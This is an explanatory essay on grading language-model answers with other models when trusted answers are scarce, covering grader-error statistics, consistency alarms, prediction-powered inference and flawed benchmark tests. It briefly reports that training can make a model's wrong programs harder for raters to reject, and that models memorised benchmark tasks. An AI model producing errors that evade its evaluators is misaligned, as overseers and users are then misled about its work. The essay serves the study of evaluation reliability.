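Some developers build chains of evaluators, using "meta-judges" that grade other models' verdicts. A meta-judge can catch a verdict that contradicts its own explanation. But the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that many layers have limited value, because the models have similar biases and mostly check internal consistency rather than truth.

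### Three ways to stop, and two cases from science

Ancient sceptics argued that the reasons someone gives for a claim either go on forever, lead back to the claim itself, or stop at something the person assumes. Philosophers usually credit this trilemma to Agrippa, and Sextus Empiricus recorded it around 200 AD.

All three positions occur in grading. Adding a grader for each grader produces the endless chain. Using two models to validate each other forms a circle. Most studies stop at an assumption by declaring expert verdicts or an answer key the "gold standard". This can be sensible, but a gold standard can still contain errors, as the faulty MT-Bench keys show.

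The sociologist Harry Collins described a scientific version, the experimenters' regress, in *Changing Order* (1985). In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminium bars. Other physicists built detectors and found nothing. Either there were no waves of that strength or the new detectors didn't work. A working detector gives the right result, but the physicists disagreed about what the right result was. Collins argued that experiments alone couldn't settle the dispute.

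The physicist Allan Franklin replied that Weber's critics had calibrated their detectors by sending pulses of known energy into the bars. Calibration breaks the circle only if a real wave affects a bar in the same way as an artificial pulse. Testing graders on deliberately inserted errors relies on a similar assumption. A grader may catch the bugs that researchers insert into programs and still miss the ones that models produce on their own.

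Thermometers are a more hopeful case. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang asks how anyone could know that mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter. Checking this requires a thermometer that is already accurate. Mercury, alcohol and air thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water disagreed in between, and nobody had a correct thermometer to compare them with.

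Scientists improved their instruments anyway. They first judged simple instruments by the sense of touch, which is a rough guide to which of two things is hotter. They then used those instruments to correct the sense of touch, for instance by showing that water is at one temperature even when it feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a warm one. In the 1840s Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, so they couldn't all be right. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he changed the density of the air, so he preferred them, although their agreement didn't prove them correct.

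So a chain of imperfect instruments can improve without starting from a perfect one. Graders could too, but early thermometry had two advantages over a panel of language models. Freezing water gave scientists a nearly fixed point that didn't depend on any thermometer's reading. Thermometers made from different materials also tended to have different errors, so comparing them exposed many of those errors. Language models often make the same mistakes, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that ten LLM graders provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

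### Estimating error rates from votes alone

One statistical method seems to escape the regress. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate the error rates of people who fill in patient records when nobody knows the patients' true condition. The same method works for graders. It assumes that a grader who often disagrees with the consensus is probably less accurate, and it gives that grader less weight in the consensus.

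The calculation searches for the TPR and TNR of each grader that make the observed votes most probable. It can start by treating the majority verdict on each answer as the truth and measuring each grader's rates against those verdicts. It then uses the rates to estimate the probability that each answer is correct, giving more weight to the better graders. These probabilities replace the majority verdicts, and the calculation repeats until the numbers stop changing.

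The model behind the method assumes that graders err independently. Once we know whether an answer is correct, one grader's verdict on it tells us nothing more about another's. Let $\pi$ be the share of answers that are correct, and let $v_i$ be 1 if grader $i$ accepts an answer and 0 if it rejects it. The probability of a particular set of votes is then

$$P(v_1,\dots,v_n)=\pi\prod_{i}\mathrm{TPR}_i^{\,v_i}(1-\mathrm{TPR}_i)^{1-v_i}+(1-\pi)\prod_{i}(1-\mathrm{TNR}_i)^{v_i}\,\mathrm{TNR}_i^{\,1-v_i}$$

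Suppose 60% of answers are correct and each of three graders has a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.9 and a true negative rate (TNR) of 0.8. If the graders' errors are independent, all three accept an answer with probability 0.6 × 0.9³ + 0.4 × 0.2³, or about 0.44. The first term covers correct answers and the second covers wrong ones.

Under this assumption, votes do contain information about accuracy. Let $C_{12}$ be the probability that graders 1 and 2 both accept an answer, minus the probability that they would both accept it by chance. It is equal to

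$$C_{12}=\pi(1-\pi)\,J_1J_2,\qquad J_i=\mathrm{TPR}_i+\mathrm{TNR}_i-1$$

Here $J$ measures how well a grader separates correct answers from wrong ones, with 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect grader. In the example, 50.2% of answers pass both graders, compared with the 38.4% expected by chance, so $C_{12}$ is about 0.118.

Two graders aren't enough to work out the rates. Their votes provide three independent numbers (the fourth follows because the shares add up to 100%), but there are five unknowns, $\pi$ and two rates for each grader. Three graders provide seven numbers for seven unknowns. Corrada-Emmanuel derives an exact solution for this case. Let $T$ be the average of $(v_1-m_1)(v_2-m_2)(v_3-m_3)$ over all answers, where $m_i$ is the share of answers that grader $i$ accepts. His formula for the share of correct answers can then be written as

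$$\pi=\frac12\left(1\pm\frac{T}{\sqrt{T^2+4\,C_{12}C_{13}C_{23}}}\right)$$

In the example, $T$ is about −0.0165 and the fraction is −0.2, so the formula gives 0.4 or 0.6.

### Good graders and inverted ones

The formula gives two answers because two opposite accounts of the graders fit the votes equally well.

| | Good graders | Inverted graders |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are correct | 60% | 40% |
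| Each grader's TPR | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Each grader's TNR | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Answers accepted by all three (of 1,000) | 441 | 441 |
| Accepted by exactly two | 184 | 184 |
| Accepted by exactly one | 170 | 170 |
| Accepted by none | 205 | 205 |

In the second account, each grader rejects most correct answers and accepts most wrong ones. An alternative account that fits the votes equally well exists for any number of graders and any rates. If we replace $\pi$ with $1-\pi$, each TPR with $1-\mathrm{TNR}$ and each TNR with $1-\mathrm{TPR}$, the two terms of the probability formula change places and their sum stays the same. Statisticians call this label switching. More votes can't show which account is right, because both predict the same votes.

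People usually choose between the accounts by assuming that most graders are better than chance. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) makes this assumption by starting its calculation from rates at which nearly every verdict is right, which steers it towards the first account. Starting from the majority verdict has a similar effect.

The assumption is usually reasonable, but the votes provide no evidence for it, and it can be false. In one experiment by Wen and colleagues, raters were wrong more often than right, yet the Dawid–Skene method could have rated them as fairly good graders. A rough fact from outside the votes can replace the assumption. In the example, anyone who knows that more than half of the answers are correct can rule out the second account.

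### When a shared mistake looks like the truth

Even with inverted graders ruled out, the Dawid–Skene method still assumes that graders err independently. Suppose the three graders judge whether an answer looks convincing rather than whether it is correct. Of 1,000 answers, 600 look convincing, and each grader accepts 90% of those and 20% of the rest. The votes match the table exactly, so the method reports 600 correct answers and a TNR of 0.8 for each grader.

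But perhaps only 400 of the convincing answers are correct, and every other answer, 600 in all, is wrong. Each grader's TNR is then about 0.57. The method would estimate that fewer than 1% of the answers accepted by all three graders are wrong, when the real figure is about 34%. No test of the votes could reveal this error, because the votes fit the model perfectly. The method has correctly measured what the graders have in common, which here is a response to convincing writing.

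*Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) shows that if we drop the independence assumption and let graders' errors depend on each other in any way, the share of correct answers could be anything from 0% to 100%, whatever the votes. The graders might vote in the same pattern on correct and wrong answers, and then we can't infer from their votes how many answers are correct. Assuming that correct answers get at least as many acceptances as wrong ones doesn't help, because equal numbers satisfy that assumption too. Without a stronger assumption, any method whose 95% confidence intervals are valid must give the interval from 0% to 100% at least 90% of the time.

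Votes can sometimes show that the independence assumption is false. If the number under the square root in Corrada-Emmanuel's formula is negative, no share of correct answers fits the votes, so the errors can't be independent. He tried the formula on three simple classification programs that sorted 1,000 items into two groups, one of which actually had 400 items. On artificial data, the formula estimated 362 and majority voting 443. On census records, the formula gave an imaginary number, showing that the programs' errors were correlated.

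With a different trio of programs on census records, the formula estimated 211 items, which is possible but far from 400. It also estimated one program's accuracy on those items at 80%, when the true figure was only 56%. The formula's estimates can therefore be badly wrong without any warning.

The same difficulty affects attempts to correct a known bias. LLM graders often favour elaborate answers, so researchers estimate the size of this preference from the graders' comparisons and subtract it. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove that comparisons alone can't show how large the bias is. If an elaborate answer wins as often as an answer one point better would, it may be one point better, or it may be no better and benefit from a one-point bias. Both explanations predict the same results. In 48 sets of comparisons by real models, every assumed size of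 bias fitted equally well, and collecting 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

The usual correction assumes that elaborate answers are no better on average than terse ones. It helps when this is roughly true, but makes the ranking worse when good answers tend to be elaborate. Xu, Zeng and colleagues found that evaluators can measure the bias by writing the same content in both styles. Evaluators then know without relying on a grader that the two versions are equally good, so a consistent preference for one must be bias.

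### Ranking models without known answers

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, a 2026 paper by Xu, Tan and colleagues at the ICML conference, shows what the extra assumptions can achieve. Several graders compare answers from different models, and the method estimates each model's quality and each grader's reliability together. The probability that grader $k$ prefers model $i$ to model $j$ is

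$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_k(s_i-s_j)}}$$

where $s$ is a model's quality score and $\gamma_k$ is the grader's sensitivity to differences in quality. In one panel, Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo had a sensitivity of 3.5 and a small DeepSeek model had 0.046. If two models' scores differ by one point, the first grader chooses the higher-scoring model 97% of the time, and the second does so 51% of the time. The second grader's votes therefore have almost no influence on the ranking.

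This weighting improves the ranking. For 20 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbot answers, its rank correlation with a ranking based on human votes was 0.996, compared with 0.970 when all graders counted equally. In simulations, equal weighting also gave misleading margins of error, which shrank around the wrong scores as the number of comparisons grew.

The method can't avoid the problem of inverted graders. If we reverse the sign of every score and every sensitivity, the best model becomes the worst and every grader prefers worse models, but all the probabilities stay the same. Xu, Tan and colleagues rule this out by requiring every sensitivity to be positive. They also assume that graders' errors are independent and leave shared biases to future work.

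They warn that sensitivity doesn't measure objective correctness, because it is relative to the ranking that the votes produce. If nine graders reward confident writing and one checks the mathematics, the ranking will mostly follow confidence, and the grader who checks may get the lowest weight. The high correlation with human votes doesn't show that the ranking reflects correctness on technical answers either, since people can also prefer a confident wrong answer.

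### What disagreement proves

Disagreement between graders shows the minimum number of errors they have made, without any assumption about how they err. If two graders differ on 20 of 100 accept-or-reject verdicts, exactly one of them is wrong each time, so together they have made at least 20 errors and one of them has made at least 10. If the company needs both graders to be right at least 95% of the time, it knows at least one has failed, even if nobody can solve any of the problems. The same reasoning gave the minimum error rate for the judges of the Open Proof Corpus.

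*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this reasoning into an automatic warning. The user sets the minimum accuracy graders must reach, such as 80% on correct answers and 80% on wrong ones. A program goes through every possible number of correct answers and checks whether both graders could have met the requirement. If no number allows this, the program raises an alarm, which in principle is never false.

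Suppose the first grader accepts 90 of 100 answers and the second accepts 40. If the second grader accepted at least 80% of the correct answers, no more than 50 can be correct. If the first rejected at least 80% of the wrong answers, no more than 12 can be wrong. That accounts for only 62 of the 100 answers, so at least one grader has missed the requirement. The program can detect this from the totals alone, without the verdicts on individual answers.

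Corrada-Emmanuel's own example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, graded by GPT-4 and by the majority vote of Zheng and colleagues. Each grader could prefer model A, prefer model B or call a tie. The majority vote was for A 5 times, B 10 times and a tie 10 times, while GPT-4 chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times. The paper reports that these totals set off an alarm when the requirement is 50% accuracy on each of the three verdicts. A companion paper, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025), reports an alarm for any requirement above 46%.

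The totals don't support either claim. The table gives a possible set of correct verdicts that fits both the totals and the first paper's counts of each pair of verdicts.

| Correct verdict | Number of comparisons | Zheng and colleagues right | GPT-4 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Model B | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| Tie | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Both graders would then be right on at least two thirds of the comparisons in every row, so an alarm at 50% would have no logical basis. The totals can prove a failure only if the requirement is above two thirds. The first paper's table captions and vote totals swap the two graders, while its text agrees with the companion paper and the table above. The swap doesn't affect the result, because the alarm treats both graders alike.

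The method is sound, but it proves less than the example suggests. The two graders disagreed on 9 of the 25 comparisons, so one of them must have made at least 5 errors. They made 21 errors between them when measured against the majority vote of other human experts. GPT-4 recognised only one of the seven comparisons those experts called a tie, so it did fall below 50%, but the votes alone couldn't prove it.

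An alarm also doesn't show which grader is at fault. Corrada-Emmanuel compares it to a smoke alarm, which signals a problem without identifying the cause. The test itself may even be at fault, if some of its questions have no correct answer.

If two graders agree on every verdict, it is logically possible that they are right about all of them, some of them or none. A new grader who disagrees with the others can therefore show that some verdicts are wrong, but one who agrees can't show that any are right. Similarly, an opponent's objection in a debate can expose a flaw, but the grader still has to recognise it.

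### How much reliability is enough?

A practical person might reply that the company doesn't need certainty, just as people measure a window for curtains without asking who calibrated the tape measure. The company only needs a grader good enough for its decision, and it can end the chain as soon as it has one.

This reply is right about how much reliability a decision requires. Suppose the company earns $100 for each correct answer it uses and loses $1,000 for each wrong one. It has 1,000 answers, of which 900 are correct. If it uses them all, it loses $10,000. A grader with a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25 lets through 864 correct answers and 75 wrong ones, which gives a profit of $11,400. The grader misses three quarters of the errors but is still worth using. If its TPR stayed the same, the company would make a profit as long as the grader rejected at least 14 of the 100 wrong answers.

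But the company still has to find out whether the grader rejects 14 wrong answers in 100, and it can't learn even that from votes without further assumptions. The tape measure is different because people have compared tape measures with known lengths, and a bad one soon produces curtains that don't fit. The company will learn about its grader in the same way if a wrong calculation makes a part break, but if nothing visible happens, it can use a bad grader for years without noticing.

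Outside information about a grader doesn't have to be exact. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer work out what follows if we know only that a grader's TPR is at least $a$ and its TNR is at least $b$. If the grader accepts a share $w$ of the answers, the share that are correct must satisfy

$$\frac{w+b-1}{b}\;\le\;\pi\;\le\;\frac{w}{a}$$

The company's grader accepts 93.9% of the answers. If tests on known answers have shown that its TPR is at least 0.96 and its TNR at least 0.25, between 76% and 98% of the answers are correct. That is enough to conclude that more than 70% are correct, but not to tell whether more than 85% are. The bounds hold however strongly the grader's errors depend on those of other graders, but they assume that the grader is at least as accurate on the company's answers as it was on the test. Weber's critics made the same kind of assumption when they calibrated their detectors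 with artificial pulses.

How much outside information a decision requires also depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer costs $10,000 instead of $1,000, the grader has to reject at least 92 of the 100 wrong answers for the company to make a profit. The company then needs much stronger evidence about the grader, and agreement from a second grader can't provide it.

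## How far can a small set of trusted grades be stretched?

A few hundred expert grades can remove a model grader's bias from the average of any number of its grades, if the experts grade a random sample of the same answers. But if the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, adding its grades helps at most as much as doubling the number of expert grades, and a lenient grader adds almost nothing. The correction also doesn't show which answers are wrong.

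### Reversing a grader's errors

A grader accepts some correct answers and some wrong ones. If we know its TPR and TNR, we can work backwards from the share of answers it accepts, $w$, to the share that are correct, $\pi$:

$$\pi=\frac{w+\mathrm{TNR}-1}{\mathrm{TPR}+\mathrm{TNR}-1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula, published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. In the example of 1,000 answers, the grader has a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25, and accepts 93.9% of the answers. The formula gives 0.189/0.21 = 0.90, the true share.

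Because the denominator is small, it magnifies any error in the rates. With a TNR of 0.22 instead of 0.25, the result would be 0.88, and with 0.28 it would be 0.91. The TPR matters even more here because nine tenths of the answers are correct. A TPR of 0.95 would give 0.945, and 0.97 would give 0.86.

In practice we have to estimate both rates from answers that experts have graded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out how much uncertainty this adds. With a very large number of model grades, the variance of the corrected estimate is about

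$$\frac{(1-\pi)^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{TNR}(1-\mathrm{TNR})}{m_0}+\pi^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\mathrm{TPR}+\mathrm{TNR}-1)^2}$$

where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of wrong and correct answers that the experts graded. If they grade 200 answers at random, about 20 will be wrong and 180 correct. The 95% margin of error for the example grader is then about 15 percentage points either way. If we ignored the grader and simply reported that the experts passed 180 of 200, the margin would be about 4 points.

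So with a poor grader, the correction can do worse than the experts alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive the conditions under which it does better. With a grader that judges 90% of correct answers and 90% of wrong answers correctly, the correction does better only if the model's accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. If the model is right 90% of the time, a grader that is equally accurate on correct and wrong answers must judge at least about 93% of each correctly.

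They tested the correction on human votes between pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the grader and estimated its error rates from a tenth of the votes. The correction reduced the average bias in the estimated win rates of all six models tested. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

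### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that doesn't need the grader's TPR or TNR. We take the grader's average over all the answers and add the average difference between the expert's grade and the grader's on the audited sample:

$$\hat\pi=\frac1N\sum_{\text{all}} g_i+\frac1n\sum_{\text{audited}}(e_j-g_j)$$

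Here $g$ is the model's grade and $e$ the expert's, with 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Suppose the example grader accepts 93.9% of a very large set of answers, and experts audit 200 answers from that set. They find that the grader accepted 15 wrong answers and rejected 7 correct ones. The average of $e - g$ is (7 − 15)/200 = −0.04, so the corrected estimate is 0.939 − 0.04 = 0.899.

The method makes no assumption about how the grader works. It does assume that the audited answers and the rest come from the same population. The estimate for an average is an old one from survey sampling, where statisticians use cheap information about everyone to improve on expensive interviews with a few. (Jain and colleagues' regression method for panels of graders also relies on a small set of human labels.)

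With the example grader, though, this estimate has a margin of error of 4.6 points, slightly wider than the 4.2 points from the expert grades alone. The grader and the experts disagree on 11.1% of the answers, while only 10% of the answers are wrong, so the differences between their grades vary more than the expert grades do.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic fix this in *PPI++* (2023) by giving the grader a weight, $\lambda$. For an average, the estimate becomes

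$$\hat\pi=\bar e+\lambda\,(\bar g_{\text{all}}-\bar g_{\text{audited}})$$

If the grader accepted more of the audited answers than of answers in general, the sample was probably a little better than average, and the estimate goes down. A weight of 0 leaves the grader out, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight is about 0.33 for the example grader and about 0.70 for a grader with the same TPR and a TNR of 0.90.

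The table shows how many expert grades, used alone, would be as precise as 200 randomly chosen expert grades combined with a very large number of model grades. The figures are for a model that is right 90% of the time.

| Grader | Right verdicts | Rogan–Gladen | Prediction-powered, unweighted | Prediction-powered, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR 0.96, TNR 0.25 | 88.9% | 15 | 164 | 215 |
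| TPR 0.88, TNR 0.97 | 88.9% | 133 | 180 | 333 |
| TPR 0.96, TNR 0.90 | 95.4% | 306 | 397 | 506 |

Millions of verdicts from the lenient grader are worth 15 extra expert grades, and possibly fewer, because we have to estimate the best weight from the same 200 audits. With the grader that has a TNR of 0.90, 200 expert grades are worth about 500.

The first two graders give the same number of right verdicts, but one is much more useful than the other. A grader's usefulness depends on the correlation $\rho$ between its verdicts and the experts', since the best weighting multiplies the effective number of expert grades by $1/(1-\rho^2)$. High agreement doesn't guarantee a high correlation when nearly all the answers are correct.

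### Why a weak grader can at best halve the work

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how many expert grades any such correction can save. If the grader's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are, no unbiased method can make the expert grades worth more than twice their number, however many model grades we collect.

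The theorem applies when answers are graded right or wrong and experts audit a random sample. It also assumes that we know nothing about the grader's error rates beforehand, and that the method treats the grader as a black box and doesn't use the content of the questions to predict the grader's errors.

Dorner and colleagues first prove that no unbiased method is more precise than the weighted version of prediction-powered inference, so the gain can't exceed $1/(1-\rho^2)$. They then prove that $\rho^2$ is at most one half.

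A more general version of their proof, which also covers graders that report a probability, explains where the half comes from. Let $r$ be the probability that an answer is correct once we have seen the grader's verdict. For the lenient grader, $r$ is 0.92 after an acceptance and 0.59 after a rejection. The variance that remains is the average of $r(1-r)$, compared with $\pi(1-\pi)$ if we had no grader. Now score the grader by the probability it gave to the truth, which is $r$ for a correct answer and $1-r$ for a wrong one. On average it falls short of a perfect score by $2r(1-r)$. If the grader is no more accurate than the model, this shortfall is at least the model's own error rate, $1-\pi$. So the average of $r(1-r)$ is at least $(1-\pi)/2$, and the share of the variance that remains is at least

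$$\frac{(1-\pi)/2}{\pi(1-\pi)}=\frac{1}{2\pi}\ge\frac12$$

A very accurate model makes few mistakes, and we can't measure precisely how few with a grader that makes just as many. For a model that is right 90% of the time, the limit is a factor of 1.8, so 200 expert grades can be worth at most 360. The strict grader in the table comes close to this limit. The grader with a TNR of 0.90 exceeds it only because it is right more often than the model. Dorner and colleagues also prove that the limit rises to a factor of four if the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model.

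Actual savings were usually smaller. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Dorner and colleagues found savings factors below two except when leading 2024 models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the grader, every factor was below two. These models are old, but the theorem is about how a grader compares with the model it grades, so it still applies when both improve.

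This limit matters most for the newest models, which people most want to evaluate. If its grades aren't corrected, a grader weaker than these models can even reverse their ranking. Suppose a grader answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and uses its own answers as the key. Models A and B both get those 80 right, but A gets 5 more right and B gets 15 more. A matches the key on 95 questions because it shares 15 of the grader's wrong answers, while B matches on only 85. Expert grades can restore the correct order. But when a model is right wherever the grader is, combining expert grades with the grader's gives at most the precision of 1.125 times as many expert grades.

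Stretching a small set of trusted grades further requires a grader that is better at checking answers than the model is at producing them. Such a grader is more plausible when the answer is a factorisation than when it is a bare number or a long proof.

### Bounds on the grader's errors

Much of the experts' work goes into learning the grader's error rates. If we knew that the lenient grader's TPR was exactly 0.96 and its TNR 0.25, each of its verdicts would be worth about 0.07 expert grades, and adding 10,000 verdicts to 200 expert grades would be like having almost 900 expert grades. If we don't know those rates, the 200 expert grades are worth at most 215, even with a million verdicts.

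Nobody knows a grader's error rates exactly, but approximate knowledge may also help. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's error rate and the grader's two error rates together, choosing the values that make all the observed grades most probable. The method, constrained maximum likelihood, restricts the grader's rates to a plausible range calculated from the audited answers.

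For example, if the lenient grader rejects 5 of the 20 wrong answers in an audit, the default setting limits its TNR to between about 0.17 and 0.38. If it accepts 173 of the 180 correct answers, the setting limits its TPR to between about 0.94 and 0.97. The ranges narrow as the experts grade more answers.

On a set of toxic comments and a set of unsafe chatbot replies, this reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as *PPI++*, roughly equivalent to having 10% more expert grades. The improvement was largest when there were few expert grades. Neither set contained technical answers, so the gain on those may differ.

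The ranges come from the same audits as the rest of the estimate, so they add no outside information. They mainly keep the estimated error rates plausible when the sample is small. They also introduce some bias, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only fixed values of the rates, not ranges estimated from the audits. Fixing the rates at wrong values causes a bias that remains however many answers the experts grade. When most answers are correct, a wrong TPR distorts the estimate more than a wrong TNR, as in the Rogan–Gladen example.

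### Which answers should the experts grade?

It is safest for experts to grade a random sample of the answers. If they pick the ones that look suspicious, or the ones they can grade quickly, the differences they find between their grades and the model grader's won't represent the rest.

However, a random sample from a good model contains few wrong answers, so it provides little evidence of whether the grader catches them. The company in the earlier example makes a profit only if its grader rejects at least 14% of the wrong answers. If an audit of 200 answers includes 20 wrong ones and the grader rejects 5 of them, a 95% confidence interval for its TNR runs from about 9% to 49%, which is too wide to tell whether the company makes a profit. If the audit covered 800 answers and the grader rejected 20 of 80 wrong ones, the interval would be about 16% to 36%, which is above 14%.

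For the Rogan–Gladen formula, experts can grade correct and wrong answers in whatever proportion gives the most precise result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest starting with about ten answers of each kind and then aiming for

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1}\approx\Bigl(\frac1w-1\Bigr)\sqrt{\frac{1-\mathrm{TNR}}{1-\mathrm{TPR}}}$$

For the lenient grader, this gives about 44 wrong answers and 156 correct ones out of 200. But if one answer in ten is wrong, finding 44 wrong answers takes about 440 random audits. People can instead insert errors into correct answers, although a grader may catch these at a different rate than real ones.

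It is easier to choose which answers experts check by the grader's verdict, which we have for every answer. The strict grader in the table rejects 205 of 1,000 answers, including 97 of the 100 wrong ones, so experts should spend most of their time on the rejected answers. They estimate the share of correct answers separately for the accepted and rejected groups, and we average the two shares, weighting each by the size of its group.

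The 200 expert grades are worth almost 790 when the audits are divided in the best way, with about two thirds on rejected answers. This exceeds the limit of 360 because that limit applies only when experts audit at random. With the grader whose TNR is 0.90, the expert grades are worth about 800, but with the lenient grader they are worth only about 220, because three quarters of the wrong answers are among the 939 it accepts.

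These figures are somewhat idealised, because finding the best division requires knowing the grader's error rates roughly in advance. The strict grader's accepted answers would also get only about 65 audits. Those would usually turn up no errors, and an ordinary confidence interval would then be too narrow. It would be sensible to audit more of the accepted answers than the formula recommends, especially if accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm.

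If the grader reports how confident it is, we can divide the answers more finely. Shen and colleagues sorted them by confidence into equally large groups and estimated the grader's error rates separately in each. They audited more answers in groups where the correct label was more uncertain. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative they tested, equivalent to having roughly 40% more expert grades. Dividing answers by subject seems less useful. When Dorner and colleagues had GPT-4 grade two stronger models on MMLU, the saving within each of the 57 subjects was still less than a factor of two.

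### When the correction fails

The first danger is applying an old audit to a new model. Suppose experts have audited a model that is right 90% of the time, and its developer then releases one that is right 80% of the time. If the grader's TPR and TNR stay the same, it accepts 91.8% of the new model's answers. Prediction-powered inference with the old audit subtracts about 4 points and gives an estimate of 88%. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives 0.168/0.21 = 0.80, which is correct. Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer the formula mainly for this reason, although it is usually less precise.

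The advantage disappears if the new model's mistakes are harder to spot. If the grader rejects only 15% of them instead of 25%, it accepts 93.8% of the answers, and the formula gives 90% for a model that is right 80% of the time. This could easily happen, since Wen and colleagues found that training can make a model's wrong programs harder for raters to reject. For this reason, Dorner and colleagues assume that experts have to measure the grader's bias again for each model.

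Harder questions cause the same problem. Suppose the lenient grader's TNR of 0.25 is an average of 0.40 on easy questions and 0.10 on hard ones. Suppose also that a new set has only hard questions, that 70% of the answers are correct, and that the grader's TPR is still 0.96. The grader then accepts 94.2% of all the answers, and the formula gives an accuracy of 91% instead of 70%. Using separate error rates for easy and hard questions would prevent this, but it requires enough audits of each.

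Right-or-wrong verdicts are enough to rank models, without any trusted grades, if the grader treats all models alike and does better than chance. *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* (Vossler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves that this no longer holds with three or more possible grades. Suppose a grader gives model A full marks on 55% of its proofs and no marks on the rest, and gives model B half marks on every proof. If the grades are accurate, model A is better, with an average of 55% compared with 50%. But if the grader gives full marks to a fifth of worthless proofs, only about 44% of A's proofs are good, and model B is better. The grades alone can't show which is true, even with an unlimited number of proofs, so ranking models by partial credit requires some trusted grades or outside knowledge of the grader.

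The experts can also be wrong, and the correction then reproduces their errors. If they misjudge 5% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, they will pass 86% of the answers when 90% are correct. As the audit grows, the estimate from prediction-powered inference will approach 86% rather than the true 90%, and its margin of error will shrink. The grader will also look worse than it is. Almost a third of the answers that the experts call wrong are correct, so if the experts and the grader make mistakes independently, the grader's TNR will appear to be about 0.18 instead of 0.25.

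We could also apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to the experts, which would turn 0.86 back into 0.90. But we would first have to measure the experts' error rates, and that requires answers whose correctness doesn't depend on the experts' opinion. Lee, Zeng and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a correct answer as one that people judge correct. That definition suits a vote on chatbot answers but not a proof, because a proof with a gap is invalid even if every expert accepts it.

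### Averages and single answers

None of these methods changes the verdict on any answer. After the correction, we know about 90% of the 1,000 answers are correct, but the 75 wrong ones that the lenient grader accepted are still accepted. A million more model grades would make the average more precise, but they wouldn't make an accepted answer more likely to be correct.

An audit can support a claim about a batch of answers. If experts grade 300 randomly chosen accepted answers and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong. In a batch of 10,000, that could still be 100 wrong answers, and the audit doesn't show which ones.

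Even the 1% is an average over easy and hard questions, so the risk for a particular answer could be much higher. Lee, Zeng and colleagues leave the uncertainty of individual answers to future work. A developer can use averages to judge whether a new model is better than the last one, but an engineer about to build something from one calculation has to check that calculation.

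## Which checks do not rest on another grader's opinion, and how do they fail?

Running a program, measuring a physical quantity or checking a formal proof by computer can show that an answer is wrong without another grader's opinion. Such a check is an anchor, because a chain of evaluators can stop there. But people still have to write the tests, set up the instrument or state the theorem, and most documented failures come from mistakes in that work.

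Answer keys and unpublished proofs are weaker checks, since the expert who wrote them may have been wrong. They still help because the expert reached an answer before seeing the model's.

### Running code against tests

Testing a program means running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. The comparison doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, but passing a test shows only that the program works on that input. Suppose a model claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards, and someone tests this with a program. The claim passes for every n from 0 to 39 but fails at n = 40, where the result is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Similarly, wrong programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues often passed every test that a rater had written.

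Tests can also fail a correct program. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks in which a model reads the description of a fault in real software and has to repair it. Hidden tests are then used to check the repair. If the description calls for an error message when a user enters a future date, but the test passes only with the exact words "Date is in the future", a repair that prints "Future dates are not allowed" will fail even though it meets the description.

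In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these tasks, which it had chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 tasks alone make up 16% of the full set. The share of faulty tasks in the full set is probably well below 59%, because faulty tests are more common among tasks that good models fail.

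The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training. This makes the faulty tests more misleading, because a model that has memorised the original repair can reproduce details missing from the description. It can then pass a test that a better programmer, working only from the description, would fail.

OpenAI also audited SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, in 2026 and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If broken tasks reject every repair except the original one, a model that fixed every fault correctly but differently from the original would score only about 70%. Someone who saw that score would naturally attribute the failures to the model.

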